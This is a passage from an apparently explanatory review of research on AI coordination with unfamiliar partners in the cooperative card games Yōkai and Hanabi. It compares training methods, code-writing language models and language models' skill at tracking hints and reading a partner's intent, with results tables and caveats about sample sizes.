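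In the small version of Yōkai, nine cards in three colours lie face down. The players must move them until all the cards of each colour are connected. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. A hint card can show several colours, and the card beneath it may not match any of them. Players can also end the game early, which earns far more points if the cards are in the right groups but forfeits the win if they aren't.

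Players learn from each other's moves. If Ann knows that a card is blue, and Ben looks at it and another card and then puts them together, she can infer that the other card is probably blue too.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Large bonus for randomness | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

These players had a memory aid that kept showing them the colours they had already seen. Five people who played 25 games without it averaged 5.7, though this sample is too small to give more than a rough estimate.

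Other-Play had the best cross-play score here, although in Hanabi it came last of the three methods designed for unfamiliar partners. Off-belief learning is harder here because hints can be misleading. In theory, its separate runs should still reach the same policy, so the gap between self-play and cross-play must come from imperfect training or inaccurate belief networks.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict the cards' colours from the players' internal activations. The predictions were less accurate in cross-play. This is consistent with beliefs getting worse with unfamiliar partners, but the models were trained only on self-play, so the players' networks may also have encoded the same beliefs differently.

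### Policies that language models write as code

Chirra and colleagues report the newest results, from November 2026. They gave language models the rules of a game, a programming environment and two hours to write a policy that would work with independently written partners. The models could test their code only in self-play. Each run started from scratch with differently worded instructions, and the finished policies ran without further help from the models.

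In the small version of Yōkai with the memory aid, code by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 in cross-play and code by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. Without the aid, the two programs scored 6.5 and 6.9, both above the rough human figure. Both reached 8.0 in the full game with 16 cards, where standard training had scored zero even in self-play.

In Hanabi, the researchers also tested policies with two kinds of human-like partner. The bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) were trained on human games, and the bot Will-Hanabi follows the H-Group conventions, a published system that human players use.

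| Two-player policy | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bonus for randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1's code | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1's code, with H-Group conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Astra's code, with H-Group conventions | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

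The method with the highest cross-play score did worst with both kinds of human-like partner. A nearly perfect cross-play score therefore shows that a method avoids arbitrary choices, but its players may still be unable to interpret someone else's conventions. A written description of those conventions helped much more. With it, Fable's code came close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself.

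The code was weaker than neural networks in ordinary cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is because belief updates that depend on a long history are hard to write as code. The neural network in the last row learned from self-play while also imitating the code's moves, and it did well with every partner.

Shared training data may have helped separate runs agree. However, in Overcooked V2, a cooking game the researchers also used, GPT-6 Astra's code beat all the earlier methods they tested, even though the model could not name any of the game's layouts.

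### Language models and grounded deduction

Other researchers have language models choose each move from a written description of the position. A model may fail to track what the hints and visible cards imply, or it may misinterpret why its partner acted. The three studies below help separate these two errors, but they used models from 2024 and 2025, all of which newer models have superseded.

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models in teams of two to five. In one setting, the game software listed the colours and ranks that the hints still allowed for each card. In another, four of the best models had to deduce this and keep notes from turn to turn. Average scores were lower in the second setting, by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts also differed in other ways, so poor tracking may not explain the whole difference.

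A further check suggests that tracking was a weakness. Another language model compared the players' notes with the correct deductions in five-player games and rated their accuracy at 0.57 out of 1 for Grok-3-mini and 0.33 for o4-mini. But even when given the software's lists, the best models averaged only about 15 to 18 points under the lenient scoring rule, so deductions from hints account for only part of their difficulty.

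Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, gave models a **belief graph**, a structured record of what each player knows and what each thinks the others know. When the relevant discards were scattered over 15 turns of play, the graph raised accuracy from 70% to 100%. When the prompt already summarised the discards, the graph raised accuracy only from 90% to 100%. This suggests the graph helped mainly by collecting facts.

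### Language models and a partner's intent

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how well models read intent. They tested 14 models in five-player teams, with 30 to 50 games each. Whenever a player gave a hint, it stated its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient then stated its own interpretation, and another language model judged how well the statements matched.

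The best team, made up of copies of DeepSeek-R1, scored 87 out of 100 for interpreting hints and 68 for predicting interpretations, but averaged only 7.5 of the game's 25 points (30 on the paper's 100-point scale). Across models, game scores correlated more strongly with interpreting hints (0.76) than with predicting interpretations (0.58). A more capable model would probably be better at both interpreting hints and playing the game, so the correlation doesn't show that better interpretation caused the higher scores.

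Sun and colleagues tested models with and without a belief graph in six positions, and the results clearly differed in only one. In that position, a player has to recognise a finesse and wait instead of playing the card a teammate has just hinted at. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right in 80% of 20 trials with the graph and 10% without it. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only about 20% of the time with the graph alone, but 100% of the time when a planning program used the graph to give it a ranked list of three actions.

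These results are weak evidence of whether the models understood the finesse, because the text of the graph included an instruction not to play the card in question, and the ranked list put the right answer first. The baselines also varied. Without help, Llama 3.1 70B was right in all 20 trials of one experiment but only six of ten in another.

In full games, Llama averaged 4.5 points with a belief graph and 3.4 without one, a difference that could easily be chance with ten games per version. Telling models which conventions to use gave the best result, an average of 6.4 points compared with 2.8, but the 6.4 comes from only five games.

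More recently, Chirra and colleagues quizzed GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on the H-Group conventions. The models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the conventions, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to positions, for example by working out what a partner's hint meant.
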